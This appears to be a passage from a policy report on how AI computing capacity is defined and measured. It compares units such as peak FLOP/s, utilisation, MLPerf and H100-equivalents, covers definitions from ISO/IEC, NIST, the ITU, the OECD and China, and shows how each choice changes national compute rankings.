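Published rates also vary within a single number format. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) reports figures for versions of the Chinese company Huawei's Ascend 910B chip that range from 280 to 400 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and from 560 to 800 TFLOP/s at 8 bits.

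### How much of the peak do real jobs use?

For language models, engineers usually calculate utilisation from the model's speed:

utilisation = (tokens processed per second × operations per token) ÷ peak rate

Training takes about six operations per token for each weight. Two, a multiplication and an addition, are used to produce the model's prediction, and about four more are used to calculate how to adjust the weight. A model with 100 billion weights therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 operations per token. If a cluster processes 660 tokens per second for each H100 it contains, each H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 40% of its 16-bit peak. The same run would have a utilisation of 20% if measured against the 8-bit peak.

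Several recent figures are near the bottom of the 20–60% range that Erben and colleagues gave as typical. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that training reached 21% of the 16-bit peak of Nvidia's B300 when running steadily, and averaged 18% when the slow periods after restarts were included. Pedersen and colleagues found an average of about 20% over two weeks in a group of Nvidia's own clusters, where they would consider 35–50% healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported the figure, so the true average may differ.

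Other kinds of AI use far less of the peak. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) measured 1.43% of peak for a recommendation model, the kind that chooses which videos to show a user, on six Nvidia A800 GPUs. According to the paper, low figures are common for such models, which spend little time on large multiplications. Assuming a standard 40% of peak would overstate this job's work 28-fold.

Developers can also get their own utilisation wrong. One training job on 288 GPUs reported 54%, which made it look like one of the best in Nvidia's fleet. Pedersen and colleagues checked the chips' internal counters and found 26%, because the framework had miscounted the operations in an unusual model design. Anyone who used the reported figure to estimate how much computation went into that model would have got more than double the true amount. Reported figures are still usually informative, since their correlation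 with the measured ones was 0.78 across 608 jobs.

Monitoring tools often use "GPU utilisation" in a second sense, to mean the share of time a chip is busy. This can mislead, because a chip waiting for its memory can count as busy. WEKA's *New Research Challenges GPU Utilization as Measure of Inference Infrastructure* (2026) adds that a chip recomputing context it has discarded is busy without making progress on the task.

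### The same hardware, made faster by software

MLPerf results give the clearest evidence that software changes what a machine can do. In one round, Nvidia's GB300 systems processed 2.77 times as much per GPU on a reasoning test as they had six months earlier. The analyst Steve McDowell found that almost all of the gain came from software, according to Nutanix's *Measuring AI performance shifts to API*. The 2.77-fold gain is within the 2.5- to 3.7-fold range that Nvidia claims for its next generation of chips.

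Nvidia also says that improvements to one software library made its GB200 up to five times faster in four months on jobs that need quick responses, according to IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026). That figure is Nvidia's own best case. Hardwareluxx credits software for a smaller gain by Intel, of up to 36% between two MLPerf rounds. Scheduling also helps. Nexithon Technologies reports that TaiChi, a research system for serving models, completed up to 40% more requests within set time limits than the best alternatives.

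These gains probably overstate what ordinary users get. New chips tend to arrive with immature software, so the first few months bring the easiest improvements. Companies also have an incentive to tune their software for a well-known test. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, complains in *About InferenceX* that participants often submit software built specially for the benchmark. The firm runs a competing benchmark, but the complaint is plausible. Even if the typical user's output grew by only half Nvidia's factor of 2.77, it would still have risen by almost 40% without any new chips.

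Software also determines how easily a developer can switch to a different chip. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, and code written for it doesn't run directly on other companies' chips. Many developers don't write CUDA code, because they work in a framework such as PyTorch, which can use AMD's or Google's software instead, so moving an ordinary model may take little rewriting. Custom routines are harder to move because engineers have to rewrite them, tune them for a different memory system and check that the new chip gives the same answers. Most of the cost of switching is engineers' time, which companies seldom publish, so there is much more public information about the results of a switch than about its cost.

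The results suggest that determined organisations can manage without CUDA. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Chip comparison*, Nvidia's B300 has an advantage of only 6% per chip over AMD's MI355X when running the Kimi K2 family of models at 95 tokens per second for each user. According to an estimate by You and colleagues, by January 2026 Amazon and Anthropic had built two data centre campuses with about 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do not use CUDA.

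But Kimi is a popular model that AMD has good reason to tune for, and Anthropic can spread its engineering costs over a million chips. A university with 64 chips and two engineers can't spread its costs that widely, so a rack of unfamiliar accelerators may be worth much less to it than its peak rate suggests.

### What the candidate units measure

Five units come up most often in attempts to compare AI systems:

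| Unit | What it measures | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s | Highest possible arithmetic rate in one number format | Memory, links, software and utilisation |
| Linpack | Measured speed at solving a large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic | The low-precision arithmetic that AI uses |
| Mixed-precision Linpack | Measured speed on a similar problem, mostly at lower precision | Real AI models and their users |
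| MLPerf | Measured speed on named AI models | Systems that nobody enters, and all other models |
| H100-equivalents | Peak rate as a multiple of the H100's | Memory, links, software and utilisation |

The Top500 list ranks supercomputers by their Linpack scores. These scores depend on memory, links and software, so they show that a machine works as one system. But they are a poor guide to AI performance because Linpack uses 64-bit arithmetic, while AI often uses lower precision. An H100's 64-bit peak is only about a thirtieth of its 8-bit peak. The OECD also cautions that such benchmarks apply under very strict conditions and may not suit every AI system in a country.

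Mixed-precision Linpack resembles AI work more closely than standard 64-bit Linpack does. The computer finds a rough solution to a set of equations using shorter numbers, then corrects it repeatedly until it is as accurate as a 64-bit solution. This tests the circuits that AI uses, but solving equations still puts different demands on memory and the links between chips than answering thousands of users does.

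MLPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, is the closest of the five to real AI work. Its inference tests specify the model, the data and a minimum accuracy, often 99% of what the model achieves at 16 bits, so entrants can't gain speed by letting the answers get much worse. But the results don't add up to a total, because a server's speed depends on the model it runs. Eight B300s produce 70,326 tokens per second with DeepSeek R1 and 1,971 with Llama 3.1 405B. A government would also have to persuade every data centre to take the test.

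H100-equivalents are much easier to add up across chips from different companies. You et al. calculate them by dividing each chip's highest computing rate at 8 bits or more by the H100's. By this method, an Ascend 910B is worth roughly 0.3 to 0.4 of an H100, and a Trainium2 is worth about two-thirds.

The result depends on the choice of number format. Nvidia's older V100 peaks at 125 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and has no faster 8-bit mode. It counts as about an eighth of an H100 if both chips use 16 bits, but only a sixteenth under You et al.'s rule, which uses the H100's 8-bit speed. The rule also ignores the 4-bit arithmetic that newer chips are good at.

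Epoch AI has since proposed a different unit for inference, the Inference Performance Index, which takes account of memory and the links between chips (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). According to the Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new ones. The article reports that a GB300 scores eight times as high as an H200 on the index, and Nexithon Technologies reports that it scores about 25 times as high as an H100.

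Together, these two ratios imply that an H200 is worth about three H100s for this kind of work. Yet the two chips count equally when compute is measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also puts them in the same category in its sales data, partly because Nvidia doesn't report them separately and partly because their specifications are similar.

### Two systems that swap places

Imagine that one country has 3,000 H100s and another has 1,000 GB300s. The GB300's 8-bit peak is about 2.5 times the H100's. The comparison then looks like this:

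| Unit | 3,000 H100s | 1,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Power for the chips alone | 2.1 megawatts | 1.4 megawatts |
| H100-equivalents | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| Agent inference, in GB300-equivalents | 120 | 1,000 |

The first country has 20% more AI compute in H100-equivalents, but the second has about eight times as much by the inference index. H100-equivalents are the better guide for training a large language model, where arithmetic matters most, while the inference index is the better guide for running a national fleet of coding agents.

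The index is an estimate and doesn't account for how mature the software is. When Epoch AI checked it against the model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output. Halving the GB300 figure but not the H100 figure would still leave the second country ahead by more than four to one.

Chip rankings based on measured performance can also change with the model and the unit. In the MLPerf results that Nvidia lists, a server with eight B300s beats one with eight B200s by 20% on DeepSeek R1, but on Qwen3-VL the B200 server is very slightly ahead, at 79 against 78. The two Qwen3-VL results came from different companies using different software, which may well explain why the newer B300 was not ahead. In SemiAnalysis' comparison on Kimi, the B300 produces more tokens per chip, but the MI355X costs less per million tokens, at $0.24 against $0.34 for the B300.

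Units based on electricity widen the range further. Nvidia reports that a GB300 system supports up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 in a benchmark by Artificial Analysis. Nvidia also claims up to 50 times the output per megawatt of the H100's generation in another test. A minister who asked how much better the new chips are could therefore be told 2.5, 8, 20, 25 or 50 times.

Growth rates also depend on the unit. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

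### Does software belong in the definition?

The evidence strongly supports including software in any statement about what a system can do. A gain of 2.77 times in six months is too large to ignore. A country whose chips lack working drivers and libraries has very little usable AI compute, however highly those chips are rated.

One argument for counting only hardware is that an auditor can count chips, and a chip's published rates stay the same after it leaves the factory, while a benchmark score goes out of date with the next software release. Another is that improvements to free software soon reach every country with the same chips, so they raise total output without changing how countries compare. The OECD takes a similar approach in its project on public cloud compute, which tracks where the computing is physically located.

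This argument works best when countries own similar chips. It is weaker when one country has Nvidia GPUs and another has accelerators with less mature software, because the second country cannot simply download the first one's software improvements. A hardware count is also only useful if it records the right hardware specifications. The threefold gap between the H100 and the H200 comes from memory, not software, so a total of peak FLOP/s does not capture it.

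On balance, the evidence supports counting a chip in full only if it can run common software frameworks. It does not support adding an amount of software to a national total, because nobody has a sensible way to measure that amount. An inventory could list the model and number of chips, their memory, how many are linked together and their peak rate in each number format. Any benchmark score would need a date and a software version, because the same machine might be almost three times as fast six months later.

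## How do standards bodies, governments and researchers define compute?

The OECD's expert group collected existing definitions while working on its own, and printed them in an annex without endorsing them. The definitions differ on basic matters. One source defines a data centre as a physical facility, another as a department of a company, and a third as network infrastructure.

Definitions of compute differ in a similar way. Some authors mean a calculation, while others mean equipment, a service, or a resource that a country has or provides. The examples in the table below come from the annex, two documents discussed earlier, ISO/IEC's *Overview of machine learning computing devices* (2024), and *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations for technology, write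 AI standards through a joint subcommittee. NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

| What compute is | Wording | Source | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calculation | "any type of calculation" | Heim, 2021 | Operations |
| A calculation | "processing that leverages infrastructures" | ISO/IEC | None |
| Equipment | "data center-grade, high-end chips" | Sastry and colleagues | Chips |
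| Equipment | "the computer chips used to process data" | UK government | Gigawatts |
| A service | "on-demand network access to a shared pool" | NIST, 2011 | None |
| A national resource | "government funds to provide particular groups with access" | Davies and Vipra | Varies by programme |

Only Heim and the UK government defined "compute" on its own. ISO/IEC defined "AI computing", Sastry and colleagues "AI chips", NIST "cloud computing", and Davies and Vipra "public compute".

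### Compute as calculation

The broadest definition in the annex comes from Lennart Heim, who later contributed to the OECD's blueprint. Heim counts any manipulation of information as compute, whether or not it involves arithmetic, and gives mechanical computers, quantum computers and the human brain as examples of computers. The definition appears in the first of Heim's four essays on compute and transformative AI, where including brains is useful because it lets readers compare a brain with a data centre. It is too broad for a national inventory, which would have to count people's brains as well as machines. It also covers more than the usual unit, FLOP, which leaves out steps that aren't arithmetic, such as moving data.

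Heim is also a lead author on the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, which concentrates on data-centre chips. Heim therefore worked on definitions based on calculation in 2021, stacks in 2023 and chips in 2024. Each suited a different task, so the differences probably don't reflect a change of mind.

ISO/IEC also settled on calculation, but in a different way. Its *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the basic vocabulary for the field, says in its introduction that advances in computing capacity helped make AI practical. But its list of AI-related terms does not include compute, computing power or processor. The list does include the application-specific integrated circuit, a chip customised for one use, as well as cognitive, semantic and soft computing, which are approaches to AI, not machines.

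Two years later, the same subcommittee wanted to define an AI computing device and realised that it first had to define computing. ISO/IEC reported that no International Standard defined the word. Existing standards for narrower terms used it in two ways. In "heterogeneous computing" it means a system, while in "quantum computing" and "cloud computing" it means a set of actions or approaches. ISO/IEC chose the second sense for AI computing, which it defined as processing that uses infrastructure to build, optimise and apply an AI model.

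AI computing in this sense is something people do with machines, so on a literal reading, a university whose GPUs are all idle has AI computing devices but is not doing any AI computing.

ISO/IEC also define "infrastructure" very broadly, allowing it to include datasets, software toolkits and even trained models. Policy researchers usually treat data and algorithms as inputs separate from compute. The broad definition is reasonable in a document for engineers, who need to know everything a program depends on, but it would not help a ministry decide whether to spend money on chips or data.

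### Compute as equipment

ISO/IEC's definition of an AI computing device is much closer to what officials usually mean by AI compute. It covers any computing device that people can use specifically to accelerate some or all of AI computing. ISO/IEC add that such a device often contains and works with its own "enabling software", meaning its drivers and mathematical libraries. They place the toolkits that developers use to write models in a higher layer. This division gives a usable answer to how much software belongs to a stack, which the OECD's definition leaves open. The stack would include only the software that the chip needs to work.

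This definition applies regardless of a device's size. ISO/IEC's examples of computing devices include phones and laptops, so a phone with a circuit for AI qualifies just as a GPU server does.

Another option is to define AI compute by the operations a machine can perform. ISO/IEC found no standard list of these either, because each manufacturer has its own set of "operators", the basic functions that developers combine into models. ISO/IEC doubted that anyone could merge these sets successfully. Some hardware would probably be unable to run some functions, other functions would run more slowly, and a merged list would need constant maintenance as manufacturers changed their operators.

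The 2024 document is a technical report, so it informs readers but sets no requirements. Its vocabulary has since gained some standing, because ISO/IEC's *Guidance on machine learning model training efficiency optimization* (2026) formally adopts it. The 2026 document describes an AI platform's computing resources as access to CPUs, GPUs or other processors, and lists storage separately. In contrast, the guidance in ISO/IEC's standard for managing AI within an organisation, which Aviso Consultancy's *System and computing resources* reproduces, includes network and storage under processing resources.

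A company that followed both documents would therefore classify its disks in two ways. The difference makes sense because the first document is for engineers who tune processors and storage separately to train models faster, while the second is for managers who need to know what an AI system depends on. The second therefore also covers where the equipment is and how it affects the environment.

The engineering association IEEE's standard 2937 is meant to measure the performance of AI servers, not to define compute. It specifies tests, metrics and tools for single servers, clusters and supercomputers (IEEE, 2022). ISO/IEC cite this standard when they discuss performance, and they warn that a device's FLOP/s does not reliably indicate its performance on a particular task. They prefer to measure throughput, such as the number of images or sentences the device processes per second.

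Throughput figures help a buyer choose between two servers, but, like MLPerf scores, they can't be summed to give a national total. The standard was originally for industry. SESEC's *China's Efforts in Performance Benchmarking for AI Server Systems* traces it to a 2019 Chinese association standard and reports that China was also turning it into a national standard.

Sastry and colleagues focus on equipment because they want to know what governments can control. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but a chip is a physical object. The authors give four reasons why compute is a good point of intervention:

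- Authorities can detect large-scale AI work, because it takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power.
- Suppliers can exclude a user by refusing to provide chips.
- Officials can quantify chips and their performance.
- A few companies dominate key steps in making the chips.

These reasons apply much better to data-centre chips than to laptops or phones, which is why the paper uses the term "AI chips" so narrowly. It also recommends leaving small-scale AI compute out of governance altogether, but acknowledges the drawback that some specialised models could be dangerous even though they need little compute. A definition limited to data-centre chips would miss the machines that run them.

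The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, makes the same argument. Its *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) explains "compute" as short for "computing power" and calls it a "measurable and quantifiable bottleneck".

Some governments count equipment to show how much they are providing. When the Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, it promised at least 10,000 GPUs. Voters can understand such a target and auditors can check it, but any chip count counts an old GPU the same as a new one.

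British definitions of compute have varied with their purpose. The independent Future of Compute review of 2023 assessed what machines British researchers needed, so it focused on large systems that combine processing, memory, storage and networks to handle tasks beyond everyday computers. That would exclude a data-science laptop, which the OECD includes in AI compute. Two years later, the evidence annex to the UK Compute Roadmap defined compute as "essentially" the chips, because it was forecasting electricity demand, which depends mainly on how many chips there will be and how much power each one draws.

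### Compute as a service

NIST defines cloud computing as a way of getting access to a shared pool of networks, servers, storage, applications and services. Customers can draw on the pool over a network at any time, with little effort from the provider. Under this definition, the machines can be anywhere and contain any kind of chip.

Standards bodies largely agree on how to define cloud computing. The OECD's annex quotes an ITU definition that is identical to ISO/IEC's, and both are close to NIST's. The annex also includes an ISO definition of a processor as a unit that interprets and executes instructions. These bodies had therefore settled on wording for processors and cloud computing well before anyone tried to define AI compute. Cloud computing was probably easier to define because it was a fairly uniform product that companies were already buying and selling.

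But the definition isn't specific to AI, and a rented email system meets it as well as a rented cluster of H100s does. The definition also has no unit of quantity, which a market needs to price an hour on one chip against an hour on another, so traders and cloud companies have invented their own units. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that "standard compute unit" alone had at least five meanings in public use.

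CME Group, which runs American futures exchanges, and the data company Silicon Data define their standard compute unit as one H100 working with 16-bit numbers for one hour. They convert other chips at preset rates. The Chinese company DataCanvas uses a "degree" of compute, named after the everyday Chinese word for a kilowatt-hour. One degree is 312 TFLOP/s at 16 bits for one hour. The H100's 16-bit peak is 989 TFLOP/s, so an hour on an H100 is one CME unit or about 3.2 DataCanvas degrees. China Telecom's cloud arm calculates its unit by multiplying a GPU's calculating speed by its bandwidth, and it changes the conversion with the task.

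CME's unit measures what the seller makes available rather than the work done, so a customer whose job reaches only 40% utilisation still pays for the whole hour.

Li and colleagues argue that units based on data sheets ignore slow links between chips, overheating and sellers who exaggerate, and they propose a unit based on tests instead. Their test values differed from the values they calculated from data sheets by 74% for AMD's MI300X chip and 31% for Huawei's Ascend 910B. They work for the company behind the unit, and nobody can reproduce their test values from public specifications, so these exact gaps are weak evidence. Their general point is still sound, because utilisation varies so much between jobs.

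The ITU treats compute as something a telecommunications network can deliver. Its *Computing Power Network* (2021) describes a network that gathers information about the computing, storage and network resources at different sites, then matches those resources to users' needs. *Computing power networks* (2025) adds definitions of "computing power" and of the network's providers, consumers, resources and nodes.

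The ITU's work programme lists four supporting members for the 2025 document: the operators China Telecom and China Unicom, the server maker Inspur, and a Beijing university. Telecoms operators have an interest in a definition that makes the network part of the product, but such a definition is also sensible for anyone who has to send jobs to distant data centres.

The ITU's vocabulary is still changing. It had earlier merged three overlapping terms, including "computing power network", into "computing and network convergence", according to *Reinforcement Learning in Computing and Network Convergence Orchestration* (2022), but the 2025 document uses "computing power network". Seven months after that document was approved, the ITU's future networks group was still sending comments on the term "computing power" to its environment group. In June 2026 the ITU's terminology committee received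 a reply about "comprehensive computing power" and "computing power efficiency", two terms the environment group had defined.

### Compute as a national resource

The Chinese government uses the term *suanli* (算力), usually translated as "computing power". The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which China's industry ministry (MIIT) and other agencies issued in 2023, treats it as a productive force that combines calculation, network transport and data storage. In a 2026 report on AI computing services, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, divides computing power into general, "intelligent" and supercomputing classes. The intelligent class is for AI, and accelerators such as GPUs provide it.

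China includes networks in its definition of compute because of where it builds its data centres. Its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" policy has encouraged data centres in inland regions to serve users near the coast. A GPU in Inner Mongolia is of little use to a company in Shanghai if the connection is too slow. A government plan for connecting these facilities, *算力互联互通行动计划*, calls for common standards and identifiers by 2026, so that users can find and rent capacity across different owners, chip designs and regions.

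China's published totals measure only one of the three parts, arithmetic, and exclude storage and the network. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the official figure for the end of 2025 as 1.59 million PFLOPS (1,590 exaFLOP/s). By the end of March 2026 it had risen to 1,880 exaFLOP/s, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. The network has a separate measure, and Huanqiu reports that data can travel between the eight national computing hubs within about 20 milliseconds.

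A single rate suits central planning because officials can set annual targets and add up cities' totals. Lian Peng (廉鹏, 2026) reports that Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has passed 125,000 PFLOPS, of which 96% is intelligent computing power. That is about 7.5% of the national figure for the end of 2025.

The three classes can overlap in practice. Huanqiu describes a laboratory in Zhengzhou that designs antibody drugs using both a large AI model and physical simulations, which are a typical supercomputing job. If one machine does both, officials have to decide which class it belongs to.

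China has also written national standards for this vocabulary. *Intelligent computing* (2025) covers terminology, and *Computing capability assessment* (2025) covers the assessment of AI computing centres. Li and colleagues cite two more from 2026 on how to convert and add up capacity for national statistics. But a national standard does not make a country's figures comparable with those of other countries. The UK's target in exaFLOP/s applies to one public programme, the AI Research Resource, while the Chinese total covers the whole country, so dividing one by the other would not show how the two countries' capacities compare.

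North American programmes focus mainly on who gets access to compute. The OECD lists Canada's Digital Research Infrastructure Strategy and the US National AI Research Resource among efforts to give academic researchers more compute. Canada's 2024 Sovereign AI Compute Strategy has a budget of up to 2 billion Canadian dollars, part of which helps smaller companies pay for compute. How much compute users receive from a fixed budget depends on its price. If the price of renting a GPU halved, the same subsidy would pay for twice as many hours.

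Davies and Vipra call programmes like these "public compute". Their definition of compute itself is a stack of hardware, software and infrastructure, and unlike the OECD they explicitly include cabling and cooling equipment. But their test for public compute is whether a government pays to give particular groups access. They sort the programmes into four families:

- general-purpose supercomputers, such as those of the US Department of Energy
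- facilities built for AI, such as the UK's AI Research Resource and the US National AI Research Resource
- networks of smaller facilities, such as India's Open Cloud Compute
- subsidies for renting from commercial providers, such as the vouchers in the IndiaAI Mission

Davies and Vipra kept the definition loose because they wanted to map what governments were already doing and to follow how the people running the programmes understood them. Other organisations use "public" more strictly. The Mozilla Foundation wants public AI to serve the public interest and produce shared resources, and the British think tank Common Wealth argues for public ownership.

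The choice of definition determines which programmes count as public compute. The US Department of Energy's supercomputers are publicly owned, but some of their work is simulating nuclear weapons, which fits poorly with a definition based on shared use. Davies and Vipra count India's vouchers as public compute, but the vouchers would fail an ownership test if recipients spent them with private companies. If researchers can use vouchers to rent machines abroad, a government can give them more compute without adding to the country's stock of chips.

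## How does the definition change the measured capacity of a country?

The OECD's blueprint uses the November 2022 Top500 ranking of the world's supercomputers to compare countries by number of machines and by total performance. China had the most machines, with 162 of the 500 (32%) against 127 (25%) for the United States. But the American machines delivered 44% of the list's total performance, Japan's 13% and China's 11%, which put China third.

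The average American machine was about five times as fast as the average Chinese one. Japan came second with only 31 machines, mostly because of Fugaku, which was then the second-fastest on the list. The OECD told readers to treat both rankings as rough illustrations, partly because owners enter their machines voluntarily.

The Top500 now omits most of the world's AI capacity. Companies own most large AI clusters, and they gain little by interrupting paid work to run Linpack and publish the score. Industry's share of known AI supercomputer performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI figures reprinted on the website Human Progress. In May 2025 the largest known public machine was El Capitan, at a US government laboratory in California. It ranked first on the Top500, but Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* puts its performance at less than a quarter of that of Colossus,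 xAI's cluster. Colossus, which had 200,000 AI chips and cost about $7 billion according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), was not on the list.

### The OECD's count of cloud regions

After the blueprint, the OECD developed its own way of measuring AI compute, which distinguishes three kinds of operator: governments with their own facilities, companies with private clusters, and public cloud providers, which rent machines to any paying customer. The OECD's *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (2025) covers only the public cloud. The OECD chose the public cloud because small firms, universities and public agencies can all use it, and because cloud providers publish more about their equipment than other operators do.

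The method counts cloud regions, the geographic areas in which a provider groups its data centres. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) describes how researchers first tried it in October 2023. They went through the websites and customer menus of three American and three Chinese providers, listed every region, and noted which of five Nvidia chips a customer could rent there. They found 187 regions in 39 economies, and 101 of the regions offered GPUs.

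The OECD concluded from this pilot that 13 of its member countries hosted public cloud compute suitable for training advanced models. Four more hosted compute suitable only for running them. The country data show that the 13 are exactly the members where a customer could rent an A100 or an H100. The result depends heavily on that choice of chip:

| Chip | OECD countries with this chip or a better one | American regions offering it | Chinese regions offering it |
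|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 17 | 17 | 19 |
| A100 | 13 | 18 | 9 |
| H100 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

If the OECD had required an H100, only the United States and the Netherlands would have qualified. Eight of the 13 countries, including Germany, France and Canada, each qualified because of a single region.

The ranking of the two largest countries also depends on which chips are counted. China led on the broadest count, with 27 regions that had some kind of GPU to the United States' 22. On the narrowest count, which included only regions with H100s, the United States had eight and China had none, because American export controls had kept the chip out of Chinese clouds.

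In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) repeated the exercise with nine providers. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI accelerators, in 33 countries. This time the United States had 26 regions with accelerators and China had 22. China was adding AI chips throughout the period, so the drop in its figure probably reflects a change in what the clouds offered or in what the researchers counted.

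Neither census shows how many chips a region has. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, three of them from large cloud providers, and none could or would give a number. Providers treat these quantities as highly confidential. The experts generally agreed that American regions probably had more of any given chip than regions elsewhere, so a count of chips would probably have widened the American lead.

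### Four tiers of chip

The OECD has since automated the method and moved to a smaller unit, the availability zone. A region contains one or more zones, and a zone may hold one or more data centres. The current version, as the OECD describes it, works in five steps:

1. Software asks each provider's public interface for a list of its regions and zones.
2. It lists the types of machine that customers can rent in each zone, with the model of any GPU.
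3. The OECD assigns each chip model to one of four tiers, based on documented capabilities and expert advice.
4. Each zone receives the tier of the best chip it offers.
5. The OECD adds up the zones in each country and calculates the share in each tier.

The tiers depend on what the OECD thinks a chip can do. Fine-tuning, which appears in two of the tiers, means training an existing model a little further for a particular purpose.

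| Tier | Uses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training, fine-tuning and inference | Nvidia A100, H100 and B300, Amazon Trainium2 |
| 2 | Fine-tuning and inference | Nvidia V100 and L4 |
| 3 | Inference only | Nvidia T4, Amazon Inferentia2 |
| 4 | No AI work | Nvidia P100 and M60 |

This system answers one question very well, which is whether a start-up can rent a modern training chip inside the country. Anyone can easily repeat the calculation from public information, and no company has to disclose confidential data.

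Classifying public cloud zones by tier is a poor guide to how much compute a country has. A zone with eight H100s gets the same tier as one with 50,000. A country with 100,000 H100s in a private cluster and no public cloud would not appear in the figures. The method also ignores government-owned machines, so the UK's plan to expand its AI Research Resource twentyfold would not change the British result. The OECD acknowledges that the data measure availability rather than scale, and hopes to add figures on energy use and data centre capacity.

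Even the shares can be misleading, because opening zones outside Tier 1 lowers a country's Tier 1 share. If two of a country's four zones are in Tier 1 and a provider opens four ordinary zones for web hosting, the share falls from 50% to 25%, although the country has lost no AI chips.

The tiers also reflect what was normal when the OECD wrote them. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its leading language model of 2020, on V100s, which the OECD now considers unsuitable for training. In 2017, Google researchers trained the first transformer, the design behind today's language models, on eight P100s, which the OECD now places in the tier for chips that cannot do AI work.

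The number of chips explains much of this. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. At 30% utilisation, 10,000 V100s could do that in about ten days, but they would need more than three years to train Llama 3.1 405B. The OECD's ranking of the V100 is therefore reasonable for a country that wants to train large new models, but not for a university that wants to train small ones. Under this ranking, a country can also drop a tier without losing any machines if experts decide that its chips are out of date.

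Some classifications look like mistakes. In April 2026, the OECD's published list put Google's TPU v3, a chip from 2018, in both Tier 1 and Tier 2. A zone whose best chip was a TPU v3 could count as suitable or unsuitable for training, depending on which entry the software used.

A country's measured capacity also depends on which providers are counted. The working paper covered Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, OVH, Hetzner and Exoscale, according to the technology site OODA Loop. The automated version has added Baidu but lacks Huawei, OVH and Hetzner, though the OECD plans to bring Huawei back. OVH and Hetzner are European companies, so a European country's result now depends more on what American cloud providers have built there.

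### What goes into the OECD.AI Index

The OECD designed the cloud count partly to supply data for its OECD.AI Index, which compares how well member countries carry out its recommendations on AI. When it described the planned index, the OECD listed AI compute among the things it should cover. The index has five components, one for each recommendation to governments. Compute fits best under the one on building a digital ecosystem for AI, because the OECD counts compute as part of that ecosystem's infrastructure.

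The index combines 28 indicators, according to an OECD technical paper (2026). Statisticians fill in missing values, put the indicators on a common scale, weight them and add them up. Compute is therefore probably a small part of any country's score. The gaps in an indicator based on cloud zones also carry over to the index, so a country could double its stock of chips and keep the same score.

The OECD, which last updated the index in February 2026, says it is not intended to rank countries or measure their overall readiness for AI. It also advises caution in comparing different years, because the indicators may change. For a minister who wants to know how much compute the country has, the underlying data are more useful than the index.

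### Adding up performance

Epoch AI instead adds up the peak performance of chips, usually in H100-equivalents. For its cluster database, researchers searched news articles, company announcements, the Top500 and GPU rental sites. They used a language model to pick out possible clusters and looked for public information on each one by hand. If the owner had not published the total performance, the researchers multiplied the number of chips by the peak performance of each.

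According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%. Germany, Japan and France, which had long been prominent in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares.

Epoch AI estimates that the database covered only 10–20% of the world's GPU cluster performance in March 2025, although it believes that the distribution is broadly representative. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and because information about China's computing infrastructure is scarce.

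Suppose that Epoch AI found Chinese clusters only half as often as clusters elsewhere. Doubling the Chinese figure to correct for this would raise China's share from 15% to about 26% and cut the American share from 75% to about 65%. The United States would still lead, but by about two and a half to one instead of five to one.

Caveats like these are easily lost when others quote the figures. *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), by the American think tank CNAS, opens by stating that 90% of the computing power needed for frontier AI is in the United States and China. That figure comes from Epoch AI's cluster data, so it covers only the clusters that Epoch AI had found.

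Epoch AI has since retired that database, and its latest country shares, from October 2026, rely on customs records and domestic chip production figures. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. The two countries' combined share is now about 82% rather than 90%.

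In these data, China's share also depends on whether chips are counted or their performance is added up. China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the performance, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that summarises the estimates. The American share also changes over time. It was 60–63% of each year's new supply from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The cumulative share of 72% therefore understates the American share of the newest supply.

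Customs records from two countries can disagree. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. An analyst would count most of those servers toward China's capacity if they used Chinese records, but toward Malaysia's if they used Malaysian ones.

Epoch AI's database of chip owners doesn't include smuggled chips. In a separate study, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all Chinese compute. Leaving out these chips could change China's total more than most choices of unit would.

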